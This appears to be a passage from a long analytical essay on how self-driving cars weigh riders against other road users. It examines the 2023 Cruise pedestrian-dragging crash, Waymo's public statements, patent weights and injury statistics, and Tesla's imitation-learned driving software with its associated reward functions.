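The main evidence about the Cruise crash comes from two investigations that the company paid for. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a submission to a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent produced a technical analysis, which is partly redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The speeds and times come largely from the car's recordings, so they are more trustworthy than the judgements about what a reasonable driver would have done.

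On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street against a pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane. When she landed, the robotaxi was about 6.5 metres from the point where it hit her 0.78 seconds later.

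The robotaxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it struck her, at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, it might have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

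It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, and thought that a human driver probably could not have avoided her. Exponent also says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before she landed in front of the robotaxi.

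Koopman is more critical. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care when they approach someone in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

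### Why the robotaxi pulled over

Moving out of traffic after a collision usually makes everyone safer, because other drivers may hit a car stopped in a lane, and the car can block an ambulance. California required driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state for when the driving system fails, much like the minimal-risk state in German law. Cruise programmed its cars to reach this condition away from active traffic if possible. Koopman warns that the name is misleading, because a car can meet the definition without taking the least dangerous option.

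How Cruise's software responded to a collision depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was involved. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane.

The software classified this frontal collision as a side impact. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software could no longer track her position reliably and placed her beside the car. By then it had also stopped consistently identifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle like a person.

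The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so the software should have kept it there, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. If either the map or the estimated point of impact had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them.

Koopman thinks the car should not have moved without human approval, whichever side it had been hit on. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car this way because of public anger about stranded Cruise cars that had blocked traffic. This is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it.

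### Goals that usually work

In both cars, engineers had replaced a goal that is hard to measure with one that is easy to program. Uber wanted its car to brake hard only when that would help, but programmed it to do so only when braking could prevent the collision entirely. Cruise programmed its cars to get out of the traffic lane after a crash, as a substitute for the broader goal of reducing the danger.

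Such a stand-in goal can be right on average and still cause terrible harm in a rare case. Suppose that leaving cars in their lanes after a collision causes an average of 20 serious injuries per 10,000 collisions, because other drivers run into them, and that pulling over prevents these injuries. Suppose also that one collision in 10,000 leaves a person under the car, who is seriously injured if it moves. A rule to pull over every time would then prevent about 20 serious injuries for each one it caused, so someone trying to minimise harm would prefer it to a rule that never allowed the car to move.

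But with the same numbers, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in 500. That chance is far higher when the car has just hit something that may be a person and has lost track of it. The car could also wait briefly for a remote assistant, which would preserve most of the benefit of pulling over because the car would still leave the lane in nearly every case.

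An explicit life-saving objective would have changed what Uber's car did, but not necessarily what Cruise's car did. Uber's software had correctly estimated that someone was in the car's path, so a planner minimising expected deaths would have braked as hard as it could, since a slower impact is less likely to kill. Cruise's software had estimated the person's position incorrectly, and a life-saving planner that treated that estimate as certain would also have pulled over. It would have stayed still only if it had allowed for possible error in the estimate.

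A passenger-first objective would not have justified dragging the woman either. Nobody was on board, so no manoeuvre could have endangered a passenger, and even a car that always put passengers first would have had to choose based on the risk to other people.

The Ford principles, published in 2022, address both failures. They would have required Uber's car to brake as hard as it could. Cruise's software predicted the collision about 0.4 seconds beforehand, then lost track of the woman's position. The principles include a rule to assume that a lost hazard is still there. If that rule had been extended to the moments after the impact, it might have kept the car from moving.

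### What the companies changed, and who was punished

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and each car had two employees on board again.

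Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not led to more false alarms. This is encouraging but doesn't settle whether the old settings were necessary at 45 mph, because a slower car has more time to check a hazard before it has to brake. The NTSB also recommended that Uber finish building a formal system for managing safety. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed this recommendation in April 2024. Aurora had completed its purchase of Uber's self-driving unit in 2021.

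Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's design had relied on her to brake but gave her almost no warning.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to update their software so that a car would stay still after a collision like the one in San Francisco. According to NHTSA, the company said an updated car would not have moved after hitting the woman.

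Most of the legal consequences concerned what Cruise had told the authorities. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October, but nobody mentioned it in several of those meetings. Cruise tried to play a video that showed it, but connection problems interfered. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

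Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to California and $1.5 million to NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. Cruise also settled with the injured woman. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved Cruise's work into its own driver-assistance programme.

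## Waymo: how a robotaxi service treats riders and people outside

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and kept its robotaxis running after General Motors gave up on Cruise's. By February 2026 it had several thousand cars and served ten American metropolitan areas, according to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). Neither its riders nor the pedestrians who cross in front of its cars can choose how a car weighs its riders' safety against other people's.

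### What Google and Waymo have said

In December 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project, gave the clearest public answer on whom the cars protect. Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'* reports that he said the software worked hardest to avoid vulnerable road users, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. He also refused to rank one person's worth against another's, "convict versus nun", which the car could not do anyway because it cannot tell who somebody is.

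Urmson's list covers only what the car might hit, so it leaves out the passenger. If we take it literally, the car in the earlier emergency steers into the barrier, because the other two manoeuvres could hit a pedestrian. A car that aims to save the most lives swerves onto the pavement instead, so in that case the list protects people outside the car more than the life-saving objective does.

He may have used "hardest" to mean a large weight rather than a strict priority order. The cars Google was testing in Mountain View also went no faster than 25 mph, according to the Volpe Center's *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), and a passenger wearing a seat belt will usually survive hitting a wall at that speed. A ranking that suits a slow prototype could put passengers at much greater risk at 45 mph.

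Two months later, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, described Google's position differently. Google had asked how it could certify a car without a steering wheel or pedals. In its reply, NHTSA (2016) recorded the company's belief that the software would consistently make the best decisions for the safety of occupants, as well as pedestrians and other road users. The letter gives no order of priority for a crash in which no decision is best for everybody.

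Google also tried to make its cars less dangerous to the people they hit. Its prototype had a foam bumper and a flexible windscreen, according to road.cc, and Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Patents Tech to Curtail Pedestrian Injuries* (2017) describes a car body that would soften just before striking a pedestrian. Such designs protect people outside and probably add very little risk for the passenger.

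David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told Berk (2024) in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* that the company prioritizes reducing the potential for human injury when its cars encounter large animals. For small animals such as chipmunks, he said, the software takes into account the danger of braking or swerving.

None of these statements specifies how to weigh a passenger's injury against a pedestrian's, or gives a rule for a dilemma crash. Waymo describes the goal of its safety process as an "absence of unreasonable risk" and says it tests each software release against acceptance criteria. A car could meet such a goal with many different weightings of passenger and pedestrian injuries. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an article by a climate campaigner, reports that Waymo also redacts information from the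 reports it must file in California, including where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long.

Waymo may have a legal reason for saying little. *Google's self-driving cars will make terrible defendants* (Higginbotham, 2015) reports that someone at a 2015 conference asked Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, about a car that has to choose between a bad option and a worse one. Norvig replied that the software would make an unsympathetic defendant. A published table of weights would help the opposing lawyers in a lawsuit.

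### The numbers in a patent

Google once published a table of that kind. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a Google patent, describes a car stuck behind a large truck that hides a traffic light. To decide whether to move into the next lane for a better view, the car multiplies the severity of each possible bad event by its probability and adds the results.

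| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
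| The lane change interferes with a right turn | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties for changing lanes add up to 8 if the car is going straight on and 58 if it needs to turn right. Identifying the colour of the light correctly is worth 100, and the better view from the other lane raises the chance of doing so from 60% to 90%, which is worth 30. The net score for changing lanes is therefore 22 if the car is going straight on and −28 if it needs to turn right.

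This is a weighted sum, and in any weighted sum enough small harms can outweigh a serious one. One injured pedestrian counts as much as 2,000 missed right turns, so a car using these numbers would accept a one in 2,000 chance of hitting somebody to avoid rerouting, a risk no company would want its cars to take. As road.cc notes, Google used the numbers only to demonstrate the method, and a patent does not prove that anyone built the system. Waymo still thought the idea worth protecting years later, when Teller and Lombrozo (2022) obtained another patent for it under the same title.

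The ratios look less arbitrary. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 5 to 20 times the penalty for colliding with another vehicle. A designer who counted everyone equally, whether on foot or in a vehicle, could easily arrive at penalties like these, because a crash with a pedestrian is about twenty times as likely to kill someone as a crash between vehicles, according to the American figures cited earlier.

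Teller and Lombrozo also let the car count a passenger's dislike of sudden stops or repeated lane changes, and the annoyance of people in other vehicles, as bad events. They assign no number to either, so the patent does not show how much danger the car would accept for comfort.

### Do dilemma crashes happen?

In 2016, Google engineer Andrew Chatham said the company's self-driving car project had never met a case where the car had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother", and that such a case would usually mean the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) also quotes him as saying that the answer is almost always to brake, because the software's confidence is highest for what is directly ahead and the car has more precise control when braking than when swerving.

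In August 2026, David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, went further and called the dilemma a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He argued that, in theory, a self-driving car could never get into a situation where it was unable to prevent an accident. The French magazine questioned this with "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

That scepticism seems right. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Even in the company's own test, careful driving failed to prevent nearly a fifth of the collisions that someone else started.

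Not every unavoidable crash is a dilemma crash. A car waiting at a red light has no options when a lorry hits it from behind. It does face a dilemma if a bus swerves into its lane on a bridge and it must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) takes this case from earlier work by Goodall. A human test driver in a Waymo car was in a similar situation. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), he reacted to what he thought was an imminent collision and contributed to a different one. Waymo argued that software monitoring every direction can prevent this.

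Keeling's main reply grants, for the sake of argument, that the engineers are right and dilemma crashes never occur. He argues that a case can still be relevant to designing a car even if it never happens. We can learn a good deal about how real gases behave from the ideal gas law, though no real gas is ideal. Similarly, he argues, imagined crashes can show which features of an action matter morally in real ones.

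In Keeling's own example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. A car whose only goal is to reduce harm has to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, and concludes that reducing harm cannot be the only thing that matters. A defender of the life-saving objective could answer that our reluctance to hit the motorcyclist comes from real life, where nobody could be sure that doing so would save anyone, but the objective would still require the car to accelerate in the case as described.

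Keeling also answers the objection that real crashes are uncertain while these imagined cases are not. He argues that the cases help to set the values that a planner multiplies by its probabilities. In the Google patent, for example, somebody has to choose the value of 100,000, even if sensors and statistics can supply the probability of 0.001%.

Chatham is still right about where engineers should spend their time, and the trade-off appears in ordinary driving anyway. Waymo (2016) describes a test driver who braked for pedestrians with another vehicle close behind. The software would have braked less hard and stopped nearer the crosswalk to leave more room behind it. This moves a little risk from the people in the two vehicles to the people crossing. It was probably a good trade, but someone had to decide how much closer to the pedestrians the car should stop.

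### Who has been hurt less

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 instead of 58. The table shows some types of injury crash.

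| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The overall figure alone can't show whether the cars make everyone safer or make their riders much safer at the expense of people on foot. If injury crashes with pedestrians had doubled instead of falling by 93%, the total would still have dropped by about 65%, and the company could still have announced a great success.

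Both riders and pedestrians are much safer with Waymo's cars, by similar proportions. Pedestrian crashes fell by more than crashes overall. The closest measure of rider safety is how often the car's own airbags inflate, which happens 95% less often in Waymo's cars than in human-driven ones.

People in other vehicles appear to have gained less. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbags inflated fell from 1.61 to 0.29 per million miles, and the rate for the Waymo's own airbags fell from 1.06 to 0.05. The rate of crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags inflated therefore fell by a little over half, from about 0.55 to 0.24. The most likely explanation is other people's driving. Even a perfect driver cannot always avoid being hit from behind, and when a car runs into the back of a robotaxi, the impact is to the front of the car behind, which is more likely to set off its airbags.

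These results do not show how the objective function weighs riders against people outside the car, because safer driving protects everyone whatever the weights. The weights would matter only in the few crashes that remain, and seven crashes with pedestrians are far too few to infer them.

The figures also count crashes rather than the people hurt in them. Federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash, so a collision that hurts one cyclist counts the same as one that hurts four passengers. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Without that figure, readers cannot judge whether the cars follow the life-saving objective.

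Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with human crashes in police records from the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the roughly one in three human injury crashes that go unreported. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. The figures leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had trouble. Hatlestad notes that three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101, after which California banned Waymo from all freeways in the state in November 2026. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

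Nearly half of the 121 million miles that Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger, according to Hatlestad. This lowers the injury figures for occupants, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, but it can't explain most of the improvement. If half the miles were empty and the cars otherwise drove like humans, injuries to occupants would fall by about half and injuries to pedestrians would not fall at all. Empty miles also don't reduce the number of airbag deployments, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

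The empty miles matter more for pedestrians, because a car can hit them even when it has no passenger. If the cars drive half their miles empty everywhere, the pedestrian crash rate per mile with a passenger is twice the rate per mile driven. The reduction is then about 85% instead of 93%, which is still very large.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) independently supports the main result. It reported that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute removed duplicate reports and bumps too small for a human driver to report. Counting all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Waymo had 68% fewer overall, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Six months earlier, in January 2026, the journalist David Zipper,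 quoted in Off the Kuff's *Are robotaxis actually safer than human drivers?*, wrote that the independent researchers he had interviewed were not convinced that self-driving cars crash less than people.

The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for its competitors.

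Some people object to the argument even if the numbers are right. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, for weighing an eventual death against the lives saved overall. Mawakana was in effect applying the life-saving objective to a fleet. That objective is easier to accept for a fleet than in a single crash, because the company is not choosing a particular person to die and pedestrians also benefit. But it does not justify tolerating a death that the company could easily have prevented.

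### Seventeen miles an hour outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who was walking to school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child, who apparently walked away without much harm. Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the software's quick reaction may have prevented a serious injury. The estimate comes from Waymo's own model, not from the federal investigators who opened an inquiry.

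Waymo left the speed limit out of its account. According to College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026), the limit outside the school was 15 mph when children were present, so the car was speeding by 2 mph.

The extra 2 mph matters because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. For a car starting at 15 mph, that square is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it just before it reached the child. It would also have covered less ground while the software reacted. The calculation assumes that the child appeared at the same distance in front of the car, but it suggests that obeying the limit could have prevented the collision.

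The comparison with a human driver therefore depends on how fast we assume the human was driving. An attentive driver going 17 mph would probably have hit the child harder, but one who had slowed to 15 mph because it was a school morning might not have hit the child at all.

This crash posed no dilemma, because braking hard from 17 mph puts a passenger wearing a seat belt in hardly any danger. A life-saving car would have braked, and so would all but the most extreme passenger-first car. The more important choice was the car's speed before anybody appeared, when there was no emergency. Driving at 17 mph instead of 15 saves a rider less than two seconds per 100 metres, which does not justify the risk to children on that street.

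In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they had illegally passed stopped school buses, according to Hatlestad.

### When someone blocks the car

A robotaxi that is designed not to hit people can leave its rider stuck. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car stayed stopped. She could not drive away, as she might have done in her own car, and getting out would have put her on the street with them.

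The engineers intended the car to wait. In Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets*, Urmson describes a car that came across a woman and a duck in the road. A human driver might have gone through as soon as there seemed to be a gap. The Google car would wait until nothing was in its way, because no rule in the driving handbook covered the situation. This is the right policy for a duck, but someone who wants to trap a rider can exploit it just by standing still.

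Waymo's remote staff can give only limited help. The software contacts them when it needs more information about its surroundings, and Tangermann reports that a company executive told Congress they "provide guidance". They can also be too busy to answer quickly. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out traffic lights across a third of the city. The cars sent requests for help faster than the staff could answer, and some sat at dark junctions with their hazard lights on. Nobody was hurt. Slotkin reasonably counts this as a success for a rule to stop and ask when in doubt, but a rider with a stranger hammering on the window would want a faster answer.

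A passenger-first car would first look for a way out that hurt nobody, such as reversing. If it found none, it would drive forwards despite the person blocking the way. If its objective were absolute, it would do so even for a slight gain in the rider's safety. A life-saving car would also drive forwards if the rider was in more danger than the person in front, so the two designs would act the same way in the worst cases.

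Those cases are hard to recognise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people block robotaxis 10,000 times and mean to attack the rider in 10 of them. The software recognises 9 of the 10 attacks but also mistakes 1% of the harmless encounters for attacks, which makes about 100 false alarms. If an attack has a 5% chance of seriously injuring the rider, driving off in the 9 recognised attacks prevents 0.45 injuries. If driving forwards has a 1% chance of seriously injuring whoever is in front, doing so about 109 times causes about 1.09 injuries. The car should therefore stay put unless a rider counts for more than about 2.4 times as much as a person outside. With a tenth as many false alarms, driving forwards would cause only about 0.19 injuries, and even a car designed to save the most lives should drive off.

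In this example, more than nine-tenths of the people the car drives at are not attackers. They might be protesters, drunks or somebody who has dropped their keys. One could argue that attackers deserve less protection because they created the danger, but that argument would not apply to these people. The German constitutional court used similar reasoning about hijackers, and the Munich planner can discount the risk to someone responsible for a crash.

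Letting the rider decide, perhaps with an emergency button, would give the car better information, though some riders would press the button because they were late. It would also raise the question of whether a company that owes its passengers a carrier's special care may let them order a car to push through a crowd. A safer button would call the police, keep the doors locked and let the car back away if the road behind is clear. Human drivers sometimes edge forwards until a person blocking the car steps aside, and software trained on recordings of human driving could learn to do the same without anyone intending it.

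## Tesla: a driving system whose priorities are learned from people

Tesla trains its driving software mainly on recordings of people driving. The software, Full Self-Driving, is an end-to-end system, meaning one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, without separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, explained the design in an October 2025 post that appears in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). The network takes in camera video, sound, maps, and the car's speed and route. Thirty seconds of this input is about two billion units of data, which the network reduces to two outputs, steering and acceleration.

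In its simplest form, learning by copying works like this. The network receives what the car recorded at one moment, o, and produces a command, π(o). The training program compares that command with what the driver did, a, and adjusts the network to reduce the average error:

error = average of (π(o) − a)² over all recorded moments

This objective function measures how closely the system's driving resembles a human driver's. It doesn't measure danger to anyone, and nobody sets a weight for protecting the passenger. It also treats errors of the same size alike, so steering slightly too far towards a cyclist is penalised no more than the same error on an empty road.

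Engineers can correct for this by choosing what the network learns from. Each day, Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving, and the company keeps only the most useful clips. Whoever selects those clips at Tesla therefore influences the car's priorities.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as other developers of end-to-end systems. Waymo says it has tried the same tools but objects to the approach on safety grounds.

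### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Elluswamy argues that human values are very hard to write as code and much easier to learn from data. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," he wrote, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. In his example, a large puddle covers the car's lane, and going around it means entering the oncoming lane. That is normally dangerous, but here enough of the road ahead is visible to tell that nothing is coming.

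In a later talk, transcribed in *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), he pointed out that a rule against driving through puddles and a rule against entering the oncoming lane do not settle what to do when the two conflict. A third rule that allows the car to enter that lane when it detects no traffic would fail on a bend, where it cannot detect what is coming. He is right that such exceptions multiply. Under the Ford principles, for instance, someone would have to decide how deep a puddle must be to count as an obstruction, as a double-parked van does.

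But the puddle is an easy case morally, because going around it when the view is clear puts hardly anyone in danger. Drivers also do it whenever it rains, so the network has plenty of examples. The case does not show what the network learns when the safer choice for the passenger is more dangerous for someone else.

Elluswamy concludes that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". The surveys give a reason to doubt this, because people approved of cars that save the most lives but preferred to ride in cars that put the passenger first. Recordings of driving show what people do when they are inside the car themselves. If most drivers keep away from lorries out of fear, even when that brings them closer to a cyclist, a network that copies them may behave as if a passenger counted for more than a cyclist.

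### Bad habits and missing examples

Drivers also break rules. In 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at less than 5.6 mph if they detected no cars, cyclists or pedestrians, according to econlife (2022). Federal regulators considered this unsafe, and some states prohibit it. Because the behavior was a written rule, Tesla could switch it off with a software update. If a network had learned the same behavior from drivers, engineers would have to retrain it or add a separate check.

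Human drivers have worse habits than rolling stops. For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015), Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins had Black and white men wait to cross at the same crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. The Black men waited 32% longer than the white men, and about twice as many cars passed them before one stopped.

Copying human drivers could even strengthen such a bias. Suppose 60% of drivers stop for a white pedestrian and 45% stop for a Black one. A network that always picks the most common action would stop for every white pedestrian and no Black pedestrians. That is an extreme case, and Tesla may well remove clips of drivers who fail to yield, but it would have to look for the pattern first.

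Cameras and training data can also introduce bias. The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that some AI systems detect dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably. With separate perception software, engineers can check whether the car detected a pedestrian separately from what it decided to do. In an end-to-end network, it is harder to tell whether the car braked late because it detected the pedestrian late or because it had copied drivers who brake late.

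The data contains very few cases in which a driver chose who would be killed. Five hundred years of driving is about 4.4 million hours, so at the rate of one fatal accident per million hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, Tesla's fleet would have about four fatal accidents a day. In most of them, the driver probably made no such choice, and a driver with half a second left mostly reacts. Engineers would not want a car to copy most of those reactions.

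In a dilemma crash, the network therefore extrapolates from ordinary driving, which is consistent with very different priorities. When braking is safe for everyone, a driver who values a pedestrian's life as much as a passenger's will brake, and so will a driver who values it a tenth as much. A network could copy both drivers perfectly without ever receiving an example of what to do when braking is not enough.

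Elluswamy has evidence that the network handles unusual events. In one of his videos, the car starts braking before the vehicle ahead has skidded into a barrier. Braking early is a safety benefit, but it was good for everyone there, so the video is weak evidence of the network's priorities.

### Rewards bring the numbers back

Copying also limits a car to roughly the standard of the drivers it copies. Elluswamy ends his post by suggesting that Tesla's simulator could take the software beyond human performance through reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. In the talk in *Ashok Elluswamy*, he described the correct actions as those that "the human took or whatever optimized the reward". Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, so it raises the same questions as any other objective function. Elluswamy does not say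 in the post what Tesla's reward contains.

Academic researchers do publish theirs. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving system in simulation on 1,300 scenes that Waymo had recorded on American roads. It is not end-to-end, because it receives the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The reward includes small amounts for making progress and keeping to the target speed, a penalty for jerky driving, and one large item when the trip ends:

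| How the trip ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car arrives | +25 |
| It hits another vehicle | −10 |
| It hits a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |
| It leaves the road | −15 |

The table does not include the passenger, the severity of the crash or the number of people hit. If we count both the barrier and the pavement in the earlier emergency as leaving the road, all three manoeuvres lose 15 points each, so this part of the reward does not favour any of them.

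The numbers also set a price on arriving. A car that never moves scores 0. If p is the probability of hitting a pedestrian on the way, and the car otherwise arrives, driving scores better than standing still when

25(1 − p) − 15p > 0

which is true for any p below 0.625. On these numbers alone, a car would accept a 62% chance of hitting somebody in order to reach its destination.

Li and Okhrin avoid this by adding a separate limit on risk. They estimate risk with the Munich group's harm formula and train the system to maximise

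expected reward − λ × (expected risk cost − limit)

The engineers choose the limit, and the training program enforces it by adjusting the weight λ, raising it while the car exceeds the limit and lowering it when the car is within the limit.

An "ethical" version was trained with a risk cost that covers everyone, and a "selfish" version with one that covers only the car. The next table gives the average risks in 75 new scenes.

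| Limit | Selfish: risk to the car | Selfish: risk to others | Ethical: risk to the car | Ethical: risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Both versions were much safer than a standard system trained without any risk cost, which put the car at a risk of 0.082 and others at 0.398. At the two stricter limits, the ethical version was also safer for the car than the selfish version. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering other people protects the passenger too. This is plausible, since a car that keeps its distance avoids crashes for everybody, but at the loosest limit the selfish car was at less risk. The two versions also calculate the risk cost with different formulas, so a limit of 0.6 may be stricter for one than for the other.

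Other published rewards make even fewer distinctions. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the car loses 5 points for any collision, whether it scrapes a parked van or hits a child, and the same 5 points for straying more than half a metre off the drivable area. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), the penalty for hitting another vehicle grows with speed v, in proportion to 1 + 0.1v. The penalty for a crash at 20 metres per second is only 1.5 times the penalty at 10, although the crash has four times the energy. These researchers were only studying how to train cars, but a company that used such a reward on the road would also be choosing whom its cars protect.

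A reward can also come from people's judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, collected human ratings of pairs of responses to 200 imminent collisions. They fitted a reward r to the ratings so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

So a one-point advantage means that about 73% of raters prefer A. The researchers wanted one version of their system to minimise casualties, but the raters preferred self-sacrifice, even when it didn't lead to the fewest casualties, and the system learned to prefer it too. Recordings of drivers would probably have taught it to protect its occupants instead, so the choice between copying drivers and asking raters can determine whom the car protects.

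### Putting the dilemma to language models

Some driving software now includes a language model. Elluswamy says version 14 of Tesla's software runs a small one that reasons in words. Researchers can ask such models directly whom a car should save.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 written dilemmas each, in the style of the Moral Machine. Each model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The table shows how strongly some of them preferred pedestrians to passengers, on the scale used for the human answers.

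| Who answered | Preference for pedestrians | Pedestrians spared |
|---|---|---|
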